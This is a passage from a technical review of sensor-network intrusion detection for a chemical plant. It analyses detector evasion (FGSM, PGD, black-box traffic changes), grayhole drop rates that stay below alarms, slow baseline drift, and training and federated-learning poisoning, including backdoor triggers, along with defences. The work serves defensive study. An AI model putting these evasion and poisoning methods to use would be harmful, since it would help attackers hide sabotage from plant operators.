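The third stage updates each node's trust score T, which also lies between 0 and 1:

new T = (1 − λ) × old T + λ × (weighted trust of its parents) − η × R

A node's parents are the events or nodes it depends on in the graph, and R is the current risk. The framework sets negative results to 0 and results above 1 to 1. Suppose the node and its parents all have a trust of 0.9, λ is 0.2, η is 0.3 and R is 0.4. The node's trust falls to 0.72 + 0.18 − 0.12 = 0.78. If the parents' trust and the risk stayed the same, the node's trust would settle at 0.3, so small deviations can add up.

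An event in the graph also inherits risk from earlier events, in proportion to their lack of trust and the weight of the link, and the effect fades with distance. If an average gives 20 members equal weight, however, one completely untrusted member adds less than 0.05 to the average's inherited risk, even though that member can shift the average by any amount. The inherited risk therefore depends heavily on how the operator sets the weights.

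Finally, the framework combines four scores:

S = αA + βD + γ(1 − T) + δP

A comes from an ordinary anomaly detector, P is the inherited risk, and the four weights add up to 1. With equal weights, A = 0.1, D = 1, T = 0.78 and P = 0.1, the score is 0.355. If the operator sets the thresholds at 0.3 for monitoring and 0.6 for isolation, the base station watches the node more closely but keeps using it. With these weights, failing the physical check can add at most 0.25 to the score.

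For high-risk events, the framework also stores a hash of the evidence in a permissioned blockchain, a shared log that a group of approved computers maintains so that nobody can secretly change an entry. The log preserves the evidence but doesn't correct a false temperature reading.

### What the published results support

On WSN-DS, Abouelkheir reports 99.4% accuracy for both PhyProvTrust-WSN and a random forest. PhyProvTrust-WSN's recall is 97.4% and the forest's is 97.1%, a difference of about one attack among the 348 listed in the results by attack type. On WSN-BFSF, both methods reach 99.3% accuracy. PhyProvTrust-WSN has a lower false-positive rate (0.2% against 0.5%) but also lower recall (97.1% against 98.5%), so it missed about seven more of the 475 attacks than the forest did.

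Neither result measures how well the framework detects false readings, because both datasets describe network traffic. Abouelkheir used real measurements from the Intel Berkeley Lab and SensorScope deployments for the physical checks. These measurements contain no labelled attacks, and Abouelkheir reports no detection rate for false readings injected into them.

In an ablation study, which removes one component at a time, the false-positive rate rises from 0.3% to 1.7% without the physical check, the largest increase from removing any single component. This appears to support the check, but the complete framework's scores in this study are identical to its scores on WSN-DS, which has no physical readings to check. It is therefore unclear what the researcher removed.

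PhyProvTrust-WSN has a relative communication overhead of 1.18, compared with 1.00 for a machine-learning detector alone and 1.60 for logging every event in a blockchain. Its overhead is therefore about 26% lower than that of full logging. A system that records only provenance has an overhead of 1.30, which is odd because PhyProvTrust-WSN sends provenance data as well as some hashes. By the paper's formula, PhyProvTrust-WSN should use at least as much communication as provenance alone, unless the two systems keep different amounts of history. Other researchers cannot repeat the calculation because Abouelkheir did not preserve the weights, thresholds and simulation settings.

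The threat model assumes that the attacker controls only a minority of nodes or cluster heads. It excludes physical destruction, high-power jamming, a complete split of the network, control of most of the computers that maintain the log, and broken cryptography. Abouelkheir acknowledges that an attack that stays within every physical and statistical tolerance may escape detection, and that colluding sensors weaken the comparison with neighbours. The attacker with ten nodes in one pump hall controls only a minority of the network's nodes, but can still control every neighbour comparison that matters in that hall.

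### Telling an attack from a fault or a real event

The main objection to all these checks is that the plant installed its sensors to find unusual temperatures. The operator wants to know when a bearing overheats before its neighbours, but the readings from that bearing look much like false data injection. *Outlier Detection Techniques for Wireless Sensor Networks* lists noise and errors, actual events and malicious attacks as possible causes of unusual readings. Faults may also greatly outnumber attacks. If each of the 100 nodes develops one fault a year and there is one attack a year, only about 1% of the alarms from a perfect outlier detector would point to the attack.

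One defence against a false reading is to check for other effects of the event it indicates. A failing bearing usually vibrates more, and its heat may spread to nearby sensors. An attacker who controls only the temperature node cannot reproduce those signs. This check works where the plant has suitable sensors and the attacker has not manipulated their readings too. In Paris, the fall in humidity matched the rise in temperature, so agreement between two sensors in the same place doesn't rule out a heater.

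Another approach is to examine how readings change over time and across sensors. In *Don't fool me!*, Illiano, Muñoz-González and Lupu use a wavelet transform, which separates a signal into slow and fast changes and records when they occurred. A fire might produce related changes at several sensors, while a faulty sensor might fluctuate on its own. Their method is designed to detect injected readings, identify the sensors responsible and distinguish malicious interference from faults, even when several events happen at once. They tested it against sophisticated attacks using simulated and real measurements, and report a significant improvement over earlier methods. This evidence is more relevant than a score on WSN-DS because the method examines the measurements themselves, but the plant operator can't tell from an improvement over other methods how many false alarms to expect.

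*Ensuring the resilience of wireless sensor networks to malicious data injections* (Illiano, 2018) warns that attacks which fake or mask events can look plausible, especially when several compromised sensors send coherent readings. *Determining Resilience Gains From Anomaly Detection for Event Integrity* (Illiano, Paudice and colleagues, 2018) adds that anomaly detection can identify serious threats only if enough genuine information remains. If every sensor near a pump reports the same false temperature, a better algorithm cannot recover the true temperature from their readings alone.

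Abouelkheir addresses this by treating a strange reading as one piece of evidence and letting a node regain trust after it behaves normally, which reduces the harm from a brief fault. During a real bearing failure, though, the deviation continues, so the honest node keeps losing trust just when its readings matter most. If the base station then isolates the node, its warning no longer reaches the operator.

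A median can hide a real event in the same way, because one overheating bearing barely changes the middle value. Wagner therefore advises against resilient aggregation for a fire alarm that must react to the first sensor to detect smoke, even though an attacker could then set it off with one node. The plant could require more evidence for more expensive responses. A single unusual reading might be enough to send an engineer with a handheld thermometer, while an automatic shutdown might need support from a vibration sensor or a second temperature sensor. The engineer would catch a node that was still reporting a false temperature, but might find nothing after an attack like the one in Paris, where the temperature returned to normal within minutes.

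## How attackers evade a trained detector

An attacker can send a false temperature reading without changing the network's traffic, but dropping packets or flooding neighbours leaves traces in the records that a trained detector examines. To evade the detector, the attacker changes those traces until the attack looks normal.

### Evasion as an optimisation problem

A detector represents each record as a list of numbers, the feature vector x, and a function f assigns that vector to a class. Researchers usually look for a small change δ that alters the answer, which Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, write as

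f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ₚ is the size of the change and ε is the largest change allowed. In image recognition, where this research began, the limit keeps the change invisible to people. Nobody inspects a sensor network's records by eye, so it matters more that the altered attack still does damage. For example, a grayhole cluster head could evade the detector by forwarding every packet, but then it would no longer be attacking the network.

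The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) finds δ in one step. It uses the gradient, which describes how the model's error L would change if each feature rose slightly, and moves every feature by ε in the direction that increases the error:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL)

Suppose a simple detector computes 2a − b from two scaled features and raises an alarm above 1.5. A malicious cluster head with a = 1.0 and b = 0.4 scores 1.6. With ε = 0.05, FGSM lowers a to 0.95 and raises b to 0.45, so the score falls to 1.45 and the alarm stays off.

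Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient each time. If a feature moves more than ε from its original value, PGD pulls it back to the limit. PGD usually finds more effective changes than FGSM when the boundary between classes is curved.

Both methods need the model's gradient. An attacker who has copied the model from a captured node can calculate it, unless the model is a decision tree or random forest, which has no useful gradient. Other attackers can train a substitute model on similar data and hope that records that fool the substitute also fool the real detector. Records that fool both models are said to transfer, and this property is called transferability.

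### Why a node may be unable to send the altered traffic

FGSM can change each feature separately, but a node usually can't. Suppose a forwarder in the plant receives 100 packets, passes on 80 and drops 20. FGSM might reduce the drop count to 15 and leave the other counts unchanged, although 80 and 15 do not add up to 100. It might also produce a record of a node forwarding 82.4 packets. No real traffic matches these records, and a simple consistency check would reject them.

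Yao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Traffic Against Deep-Learning-Based Intrusion Detection System in Industrial IoT*, include the missing steps in their formula. The attacker looks for the smallest δ for which

F(E(R(x + δ))) ≠ F(E(x))

In this version, x is the traffic itself. R keeps the altered traffic within the rules of the protocol, E extracts the features, and F classifies them. An attacker cannot derive the packets directly from a desired feature value, because many different packet sequences produce the same value, such as the same number of bytes per second.

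Yao and colleagues therefore change the packets' timing, protocol and payload size, then recalculate the features. They tested nine deep-learning detectors on two datasets of device traffic. Their measure of the increase in evasion peaked at 99%, and reached 30% when the attacker did not know exactly which features the detector used. Their packets could grow to 1,500 bytes, but the radios in MICAz and TelosB nodes send at most 127 bytes per packet, which leaves an attacker less room for padding.

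In a sensor network, other nodes also record some of the evidence. A malicious forwarder in the plant would control only part of its own record:

| Feature | Who records it | Can the forwarder change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Packets sent to it | The senders and monitors | No |
| Packets it passes on | The next node or base station | Only by dropping fewer or more |
| Share of packets lost | The detector, from both counts | Only through the packets it passes on |
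| Its battery level | The forwarder itself | Yes, by reporting a false value |

A test that lets the attacker freely change all four values overstates the danger from one compromised node. The test may be realistic if the attacker also controls the senders and the monitors.

### How much a grayhole attacker can drop

Suppose the plant's readings travel over several radio hops, and forwarders pass packets on without merging them. Interference causes a natural loss of 10% at each hop, and the detector raises an alarm if more than 25% go missing. If a compromised forwarder drops a share d of the packets that would otherwise get through, it stays below the alarm as long as

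(1 − 0.10) × (1 − d) ≥ 0.75

d ≤ 1 − 0.75 / 0.90 ≈ 16.7%

The attacker has to let at least five packets in six through, so the detector limits the damage even when the attacker evades it.

In practice the limit is tighter, because the number of lost packets varies. If the detector checks 100 packets at a time and losses are independent, a forwarder that drops 16.7% would set off the alarm in nearly half the checks. One that drops 8% would set it off in about 2% of checks, which gives an even chance of at least one alarm in 35 checks.

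An attacker that drops only a small share of packets can still drop the ones that matter most. A forwarder that relays equal traffic from 13 nodes could drop every packet from one of them, such as the node on a failing pump, while dropping less than 8% of the total. Counting losses for each source would expose this attack, because one source would have lost all its packets.

Several compromised forwarders on one route can do much more damage. If each drops the maximum of 16.7%, the average loss at every hop is 25%, but the effects multiply:

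| Compromised forwarders on the route | Packets arriving without an attack | Packets arriving with the attack | Share of expected packets lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 75% | 17% |
| 3 | 73% | 42% | 42% |
| 5 | 59% | 24% | 60% |

If the source numbered its packets, the base station could detect this by counting the gaps over the whole route. With three forwarders, 42% of the packets would arrive instead of the expected 73%. That difference would reveal a problem on the route, but not which forwarder caused it.

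### An early test on sensor-network records

Most early experiments on evading intrusion detectors used records from ordinary computer networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (2021) lists studies from 2019 to 2021, including several that used CICIDS2017 and NSL-KDD. In *Application and Mitigation of the Evasion Attack*, Lurski and Younis (2021) instead targeted a deep-learning detector for the four types of attack in WSN-DS, the simulated sensor-network dataset.

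Adversarial training adds correctly labelled examples of altered attacks to the training data so that the model learns to recognise them. Outlier detection rejects records that look unlike the training data. In one test, using both defences together reduced the possible attack space, the range of altered records an attacker could use, by a factor of nearly 100.

This is a large reduction, but an attacker needs only one altered record that evades the detector and that a node can produce. The size of the attack space also does not measure the attacker's success rate, because the remaining records may be easy or almost impossible to find. Lurski and Younis applied their attack to a dataset, so their result does not show that a live cluster head could produce the same changes while its members and monitors kept their own counts.

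### A black-box attack on IoT traffic

In *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker outside the network who could not see the detector, its settings or its training data. They used two datasets, ToN-IoT and BoT-IoT, recorded on testbeds of internet-connected devices and computers. They gave half of each dataset to the defender and half to the attacker, who used it to train a substitute model.

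The attack moves malicious traffic towards the average of normal traffic. It directly changes only three features: the length of an exchange, the number of packets the attacker sends and the number of bytes they contain. Five others, such as packets per second, follow from these. The attacker cannot change the remaining five, which include the replies and the port numbers. The algorithm tries all seven combinations of the three changeable features, using larger changes at each step, and stops when the substitute model classifies the record as normal or after ten steps.

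Small delays were often enough to evade detection. The average change in duration was at most 1.17 seconds, yet XGBoost's detection of distributed denial-of-service attacks fell from 100% to 14% on BoT-IoT and from 96% to 38% on ToN-IoT. Detection of backdoor attacks fell from over 90% to under 10% for every model.

Debicha and colleagues then put a filter in front of the detector. It consists of 13 small models, one for each feature, each trained to recognise altered traffic. More reliable models have more influence on the final decision. The researchers compared two ways of combining the answers, and the better one (Dempster–Shafer fusion, which combines degrees of belief) gave these average detection rates for altered attacks:

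| Defender's model | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 49% | 68% |
| Random forest | 53% | 70% |
| Decision tree | 52% | 63% |
| XGBoost | 64% | 74% |

Even with the filter, between a quarter and more than a third of the altered attacks got through. The other method, Bayesian fusion, made detection worse in one case. When the attacker used a random forest as the substitute, the defender's decision tree detected 39% of altered attacks instead of 50%. The researchers trained the filter on examples from the same attack method they used to test it, so a different attack method might evade it more often. Their tables don't show how often the filter flags legitimate traffic.

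The attack may be weaker in practice too, because the attacker's half of the data came from the same testbed as the defender's. An outsider who built an imitation of the chemical plant would probably have a less accurate substitute. The changes would also be harder to make under LEACH, where a member that delayed its packet by a second could miss its time slot.

### Which models resist evasion best

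Small decision trees use less of a node's battery than large neural networks, so it matters whether they are easier to evade. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) compared two neural networks and a random forest in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. They used ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of about 1.2 million traffic records from internet-connected devices. They gave the attacker full knowledge of both neural networks, but attacked the random forest by reusing records altered to fool the first network.

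| Model | Accuracy without an attack | FGSM, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "CNN" | 99.1% | 95.5% | 85.4% | 28.7% |
| LSTM | 99.4% | 85.0% | 68.6% | 29.6% |
| Random forest | 99.98% | 26.8% | 26.9% | 28.0% |

Raj and colleagues conclude that high accuracy on ordinary data can be misleading, and they recommend the CNN. Their results support the first point well, because the forest made almost no mistakes on the original records but failed when each feature changed by one hundredth of a standard deviation. They attribute this failure to the forest's sharp thresholds, since a tiny change can move a record to the other side of a test such as "more than 18 packets".

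The recommendation is less convincing. A CNN (convolutional neural network) normally looks for local patterns by sliding small filters across the data, but the model in this study has only fully connected layers. The features also include an identifier and a time for each exchange. A forest could learn when each attack happened during the recording, and a small shift in time could then move an attack into a normal period. If the times had a standard deviation of one day, a change of 0.01 standard deviations would be about 14 minutes. An attacker can't simply edit the recorded time, because the defender's equipment records it.

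The forest's accuracy under attack is also almost exactly 26.9%, the share of normal records in the test set, so it may have labelled nearly everything normal, which would be a serious failure. But Raj and colleagues altered the normal records as well as the attacks, whereas a real attacker would want to alter only the attacks. They acknowledge that their FGSM and PGD changes produce broken network packets.

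Debicha and colleagues used a more restricted attack and got different results. Without a defence, their random forest still caught 53% of altered attacks, slightly more than the decision tree and k-nearest neighbours. XGBoost, which is also built from trees, caught the most. The datasets and attacks differ, so the plant's operator could not use either ranking to choose a model. A better test would use the same features from the plant for every candidate and allow only changes that a compromised node could make.

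### A robustness claim without sensor-network data

In *An efficient data driven framework for intrusion detection in wireless sensor networks*, Sinha, Sahu and colleagues (2025) claim their detector is lightweight, resists evasion and suits sensor networks. It combines a convolutional network with a recurrent one. They train it simultaneously for accuracy, resistance to altered inputs and good performance on new data.

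Sinha and colleagues tested their method on NSL-KDD, CICIDS2017, UNSW-NB15 and CTU-13, all of which contain traffic from ordinary computer networks. They report better robustness and transferability, and their tests across datasets are stronger evidence than a random split of one dataset. But resisting small changes to internet traffic is a different task from recognising a grayhole cluster head that drops 8% of its packets.

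The word "lightweight" also needs a measurement on a node, because a recurrent network can use far more energy than a small model.

### What the defences cost on a small device

Adversarial training can be written as

minimise over θ: the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε ]

The inner part finds the most damaging change to each training record, and the outer part adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the resulting error. Finding each change with 40 steps of PGD requires about 40 extra gradient calculations per record. A workstation can do this training before deployment, so if the model stays the same size, running it on a node uses no more energy.

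The defence works best against the kinds of changes used in training, and Ennaji and colleagues stress that these need to be varied and realistic. It can also increase false alarms. If training the plant's detector on grayhole attacks that drop fewer packets lowers the alarm threshold from 25% to 17%, the most a malicious forwarder can drop on average falls from 16.7% to 7.8%. But an honest forwarder with a natural loss of 10% then sets off the alarm in about 1% of 100-packet checks, up from about four in a million. Real interference often comes in bursts, which would raise both false-alarm rates.

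An ensemble forces an attacker to fool several models, but it takes longer to run. Debicha and colleagues' filter increased the time per classification by a factor of about 2.3. If energy rose by the same factor, a small model in the plant would use about 0.35 mJ instead of 0.15 mJ, still far less than the 27 mJ spent overhearing neighbours. Memory could be a bigger obstacle than energy for that model. The recurrent network in Alfarra and AbuSamra's estimate would use 690 mJ instead of 300 mJ, so it belongs on a gateway.

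Outlier rejection can take very little computation when it checks simple relationships, such as whether the received, forwarded and dropped packets add up. It catches careless changes that create records no real traffic could produce. It is weaker against attacks like Debicha and colleagues' that move records towards the average of normal traffic, because the altered record may look more typical than the original. A stricter limit catches more of these attacks but also rejects more legitimate nodes with unusual traffic.

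The operator could also choose features that no single attacker controls. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2023) describes an earlier defence that scores features by how well they resist manipulation and removes or masks the weak ones. A packet counter that each source adds and authenticates with its own key would be a good choice for the plant, because a forwarder can drop the packet but can't alter the counter.

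The CC2420 radio sends a two-byte counter in 0.064 milliseconds at its data rate of 250 kilobits per second. At 60 mW this uses about 0.004 mJ, so the counter is one of the lowest-energy defences available. However, it conflicts with aggregation in LEACH, as do authentication codes on individual readings. A compromised source could also misreport how many packets it sent.

### Would a real attacker bother?

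elShehaby and Matrawy argue that most published evasion attacks are impractical. An outsider normally can't see a detector's answers, so there is nothing to guide repeated attempts, and changes to a feature vector may not correspond to working traffic. They cite Apruzzese and colleagues' phrase "Real attackers don't compute gradients", which summarises a failure to find any real attacker who had done so. Someone who wants to stop the plant's readings could jam the radio channel or smash the nodes with a hammer.

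This is a good reason to plan for jamming and broken nodes before buying protection against PGD. Jamming and broken nodes are easy to notice, however, so a contractor who wants to hide a failing pump has more reason to drop a few chosen packets and keep the network running. The contractor does not need a gradient to do this, and it may be enough to drop fewer packets and watch whether anyone responds.

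The argument about hidden answers is also weaker when the detector runs on unattended nodes, where an attacker may be able to copy the model. Ennaji and colleagues propose making small, changing alterations to a detector's traffic features to confuse attackers who probe it. This could mislead an attacker who learns from the live system's response times, but it would be less effective against one who has also copied the program that makes the alterations.

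elShehaby and Matrawy tested another defence, which is to keep retraining the model on recent data. In their experiments this reduced the effectiveness of gradient-based attacks even without adversarial training, since the attacker's calculations applied to an older model. Sending a new model to the plant's nodes need not use much energy. A 20-kilobyte model would fit into 200 packets of 100 bytes, and receiving them at 0.3 mJ each would take 60 mJ, about one minute of a node's normal energy use. The larger risk is in the new training data, because some of it would come from nodes that an attacker may already control.

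## How compromised nodes poison training

If the chemical plant retrains its detector every month on records from its own nodes, captured nodes can supply records that make the next model treat an attack as normal. This poisoning can affect a model that the base station trains on collected records or one that several devices train together.

### Wrong labels and false features

Operators cannot investigate every record from a live network, so they might label all records that raised no alarm as normal. If a grayhole node avoids the alarm by dropping only 8% of the packets it should forward, its records enter the training data labelled as normal, and the next model is more likely to classify similar behaviour as normal.

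The attacker may need very few false records. Suppose one final branch of a decision tree covers cluster heads that forward 60% to 70% of the expected packets, and its 40 training records are all correctly labelled as grayhole attacks. If the attacker adds 41 similar records labelled "normal", most records in that branch are now "normal", and the tree accepts such heads unless another feature separates the false records from the real ones. In a dataset the size of WSN-DS, 41 records are about 0.01% of the data, so the overall accuracy would barely change.

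Balancing a dataset with artificial records can multiply the damage from false ones. When Talukder and colleagues balanced WSN-DS, the flooding class grew about a hundredfold, so one false record in that class would, on average, give rise to about 100 artificial ones.

Checking the labels does not reveal false feature values. A captured node could behave normally but report high energy use, and an engineer would correctly label its records as normal. With enough of these records, the model learns that high energy use is a poor sign of flooding. An attacker could also make the detector flag uncompromised nodes until the operator starts to ignore its alerts.

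### When the detector keeps relearning

A slow drift can evade an anomaly detector that keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour, just as it evaded the moving average of temperatures. Suppose the plant's forwarders normally lose 10% of their packets to interference. Each week the base station calculates each forwarder's average loss, and it raises an alarm if that forwarder's loss the following week is more than 15 percentage points higher. A compromised forwarder can raise its total loss to 20% in the first week, 30% in the second, 40% in the third and 50% in the fourth without triggering the alarm, because each week's attack raises the limit for the next.

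A shared baseline restricts the attacker much more. If the base station averages the losses of n forwarders, of which k are compromised, the highest loss that the attacker can reach without an alarm is

L = b + m × n / (n − k)

where b is the natural loss and m is the allowed margin. With one compromised forwarder out of 20, the limit settles at 25.8%, barely above the original 25%. With ten out of 20 it rises to 40%. These figures ignore random variation. The shared baseline also has a disadvantage, because an honest forwarder with a weak radio link that always loses 30% would set off the alarm every week.

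### A baseline recorded during an attack

An attacker who compromises the network before the operator records the baseline does not need to shift it later. Suppose a contractor installs a malicious forwarder that drops 40% of its packets from the first day. The base station records 40% loss as normal for that forwarder and allows up to 55%. If the contractor later stops the attack, the loss falls to 10%, and a detector that flags changes in either direction raises its first alarm only after the attack has stopped.

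Testing the detector on other records from the same period would not expose the problem, because the attack is in those records too. The operator needs an independent reference. Almomani and colleagues checked their simulation against equations for LEACH, and an operator could similarly check the plant's packet counts where the protocol fixes them in advance. Engineers could also measure each radio link with trusted equipment during installation. If a link that lost 10% of its packets in that test later lost 40%, the operator would need to explain the difference before using the data for training.

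### How federated learning works

Federated learning keeps the records on the devices and proceeds in rounds:

1. An aggregator sends the current model to the participants.
2. Each participant trains the model on its own records.
3. Each participant returns its new parameters, or the change in them, to the aggregator.
4. The aggregator combines the results into a new shared model and starts the next round.

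The usual way to combine them is federated averaging. If participant i has nᵢ records and returns the parameters wᵢ, the new model is

w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + n_K w_K) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K)

The aggregator never sees the records, so it cannot easily check how many a participant has. If nine honest participants have 1,000 records each and a tenth participant falsely claims 9,000, the false claim gives that participant's update half the weight in the average.

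In a sensor network the participants would usually be cluster heads or gateways, because training needs far more memory and computation than running a finished model. *WeiDetect* (Sameera, Vinod and colleagues, 2025) assigns training to gateways that capture the traffic of nearby devices. Gateways suit the plant better than LEACH cluster heads, which change every round and so have little time to collect records.

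### What a compromised participant can send

With data poisoning, the participant still runs the normal training procedure. Model poisoning lets the attacker choose the size of the change that the participant sends. Suppose nine honest participants each want to raise a parameter by 1.0, while a compromised one sends −20. With equal weights, the average is

(9 × 1.0 − 20) / 10 = −1.1

One participant in ten has reversed the direction of training. The median of the same ten updates is 1.0.

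A backdoor makes the model give a wrong answer only when a particular signal, the trigger, is present. An attacker can insert one by either method. In the plant, the trigger might be a cluster head sending exactly two advertisements instead of one. The poisoned model would accept any head that did this but still catch ordinary grayhole heads, so its score on clean test data could remain high. Sameera and colleagues describe an earlier experiment using traffic from 46 devices, in which compromised devices inserted a backdoor that made a federated detector classify malicious traffic as harmless.

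Huang, Otal and Canbaz (2024), in *Federated Learning in Adversarial Environments*, tested data poisoning on real hardware. A Raspberry Pi 4 combined model updates from three, four or five Jetson Nanos, which are small computers with graphics processors. The traffic came from a dataset of attacks on DNP3, a protocol for industrial control systems. One participant gave wrong labels to 70% of its records in six of the 11 classes.

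The attack left the shared model's final accuracy only slightly below the roughly 70% it reached on clean data, and adding honest participants reduced the damage. The damage was small partly because the attacker only changed labels. Huang and colleagues used plain averaging and tested no defence, and a participant that sent exaggerated parameters could have done more harm.

### Three safer ways to combine updates

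The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately. Like a median of sensor readings, it limits the influence of attackers as long as they are fewer than half of the participants.

The trimmed mean also treats each parameter separately. If the aggregator removes the f highest and f lowest values before averaging, it can tolerate up to f attackers. At least one value has to remain, so f must be less than half the number of participants.

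Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares whole updates. The aggregator adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of participants and f is the assumed number of attackers. It uses the update with the lowest total and discards the others. Krum's guarantee requires n to be at least 2f + 3. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several updates with the lowest totals.

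| Participants | Attackers tolerated by the median | By the trimmed mean | By Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 20 | 9 | 9 | 8 |

The trimmed-mean figures assume that the aggregator removes as many values as possible. In the group of ten, it discards eight updates and averages the other two.

### Staying within the honest spread

"Tolerates" means that attackers within these limits cannot move the result arbitrarily far. They can still move it. Suppose seven honest participants send updates of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 for one parameter, and three attackers all send 0.8. No value looks unusual, and three attackers in ten is within every limit in the table. With f set to 3, the results are:

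| Method | Result without the attackers | Result with the attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.0 | 0.875 |
| Median | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Krum | 1.0 or a nearby honest value | 0.8 |

The plain average moves least here, although it was the only method that failed against the update of −20. Krum chooses the attackers' value because their three identical updates are at zero distance from one another.

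The shift can build up over many rounds. If the attackers moved the median by 0.15 in each of 20 rounds, the parameter would end up 3.0 away from its proper value. In practice, the total would probably be smaller, because honest participants' updates would start to move the parameter back as the model fitted their data less well. The attackers can choose a plausible value by training on their own records and watching how the shared model changes from round to round.

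### WeiDetect and the value of trusted data

In WeiDetect, the aggregator also tests each participant's model on a validation set hidden from the participants. It calculates an F1 score for each model, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a flexible statistical curve, to the scores and averages a fixed number of the models that rank highest on that curve.

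The fitted curve rises steadily with the F1 score, so ranking models by their position on the curve gives the same order as ranking them by F1 score. As described, the method's protection therefore comes from the trusted validation data rather than from the Weibull distribution.

Sameera and colleagues simulated 20 participants, three of them malicious (15%). The attackers altered some of their records from one class so that the current model misclassified them. On CIC-Darknet2020, with 10% of the attackers' records in that class altered by FGSM, the undefended model's recall for the class fell from 76.1% to 3.6%. With WeiDetect it was 74.6%. The F1 scores across all classes in the same kind of attack were:

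| Method | CIC-Darknet2020 | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 76.0% | 91.8% |
| Krum | 75.5% | 92.7% |
| Median | 74.8% | 87.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 77.5% | 88.8% |
| FLAME (groups similar updates and limits large ones) | 84.9% | 93.2% |
| WeiDetect | 87.0% | 93.3% |

The median did worse than plain averaging on both datasets, even though only three of the 20 participants were malicious. On the second dataset, WeiDetect had almost the same overall F1 as FLAME, though Sameera and colleagues report better recall for the attacked class.

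These results are limited evidence about detecting intrusions in a sensor network. The four classes in CIC-Darknet2020 record only whether traffic used Tor or a virtual private network, tools that hide its origin or content. The researchers kept eight kinds of attack from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 but no normal traffic, so that test could not show whether poisoning makes the model label an attack as normal. The threat model also assumed that attackers could change only their training records, which excluded a participant that sent −20 directly. It also excluded any case with more than a third of participants compromised.

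The validation set has to be good as well as trustworthy. Sameera and colleagues filled theirs with records a model already classified correctly with more than 90% confidence, which leaves out the difficult cases. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, they found that WeiDetect needed at least 90% of the set to identify malicious models effectively. A backdoored model could also pass the test if no validation record contained the trigger.

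### A defence based on trust between participants

*Adaptive graph attention-based federated learning for IoT intrusion detection*, published in PeerJ Computer Science in 2025, describes AGAT-FL, a defence that builds a graph linking participants that have similar traffic or communicate with each other. A neural network weights each participant's update using this graph and the participant's past behaviour. A separate filter rejects updates that are unusually far from earlier ones, taking into account how the parameters normally vary together.

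AGAT-FL reached 94.0% accuracy on N-BaIoT, which contains traffic from infected household and office devices, and 91.0% on CIC-ToN-IoT. Plain averaging reached 89.2% and 86.7%. A chart in the paper shows accuracy falling slowly until about 20% of the participants are poisoned, and faster after that.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from resisting poisoning. All four headline scores on CIC-ToN-IoT match those the paper lists elsewhere for "no attack". AGAT-FL's accuracy fell to 79.5% in the strongest FGSM test on that dataset. The evidence for N-BaIoT is better, because the paper reports the same 94.0% in a test with several kinds of poisoning, where averaging reached 88.3% with the same type of detector. But the paper does not compare AGAT-FL with Krum or the median, so an operator can't tell whether the more complicated method is worth using.

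*Federated Defense in the Medical Edge* compares its own method with averaging and Krum. In a simulation of 20 gateways for medical devices, with 30% of them flipping labels, averaging reached 82.1% accuracy, Krum 92.1% and the paper's method 97.1%. The paper's method also reduced a backdoor's success rate from 91.5% to 6.8%. Krum's large gain over averaging contrasts with its poor results on CIC-Darknet2020, which suggests that its value depends heavily on the attack and on how similar the participants' data are.

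### When honest participants look malicious

All these defences treat unusual updates or poor models as suspicious, but honest participants can produce both. In the plant, one gateway may serve a quiet storage area while another serves a pump hall with constant radio interference, so their models will differ even if both are honest. Sameera and colleagues gave their participants very uneven shares of each class and attribute the weak results of Krum and Multi-Krum partly to the loss of honest updates.

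Discarding outliers can defeat the purpose of training together. Suppose ten gateways take part and only one has seen a scheduling attack. For a parameter that helps recognise that attack, this gateway sends 5.0 and the other nine send 0. The average is 0.5, so the shared model learns something about the attack. The median is 0, and so is a trimmed mean that removes one value from each end. Both methods discard the only useful contribution because it looks like an attempt at poisoning.

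WeiDetect may reject the same gateway if the gateway's model does badly on the other classes in the validation set, or may keep it if the set contains enough scheduling attacks. The AGAT-FL paper acknowledges that its method may also treat honest participants unfairly if they join late or send updates irregularly. Battery-powered nodes that sleep or lose their radio link would often fit that description.

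### Too few participants

If the plant has one gateway in each of its five halls, one compromised gateway is 20% of the participants. That exceeds the 15% in the WeiDetect experiments and equals the share at which AGAT-FL begins to weaken. Krum cannot tolerate two compromised gateways, and three give the attacker control of the median.

Using cluster heads would draw participants from all 100 nodes, but LEACH chooses only about five heads at a time. If ten nodes are compromised and five heads are chosen at random for each training round, the chance that at least three heads are compromised is about 0.66%. In such a round, the attacker can set the median to any value. The chance of at least one such round in 100 independent rounds is about 49%. An attacker would not have to wait for one, since a malicious node can ignore the LEACH draw and declare itself a cluster head.

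Waiting for more updates before combining them would help. If the aggregator collected an update from each of 50 nodes, an attacker with ten nodes could never form a majority. However, training would take longer, and every node would have to be able to train the model.

### Federated detectors for sensor networks

Researchers often give privacy as a reason for using federated learning in sensor networks. For example, Gupta, Ravisankar and colleagues propose a federated random forest in *Enhanced reliability in wireless sensor networks* to protect private data and improve detection. Privacy matters when hospitals or companies train a model together, but one operator owns all the nodes in the plant and already receives their readings.

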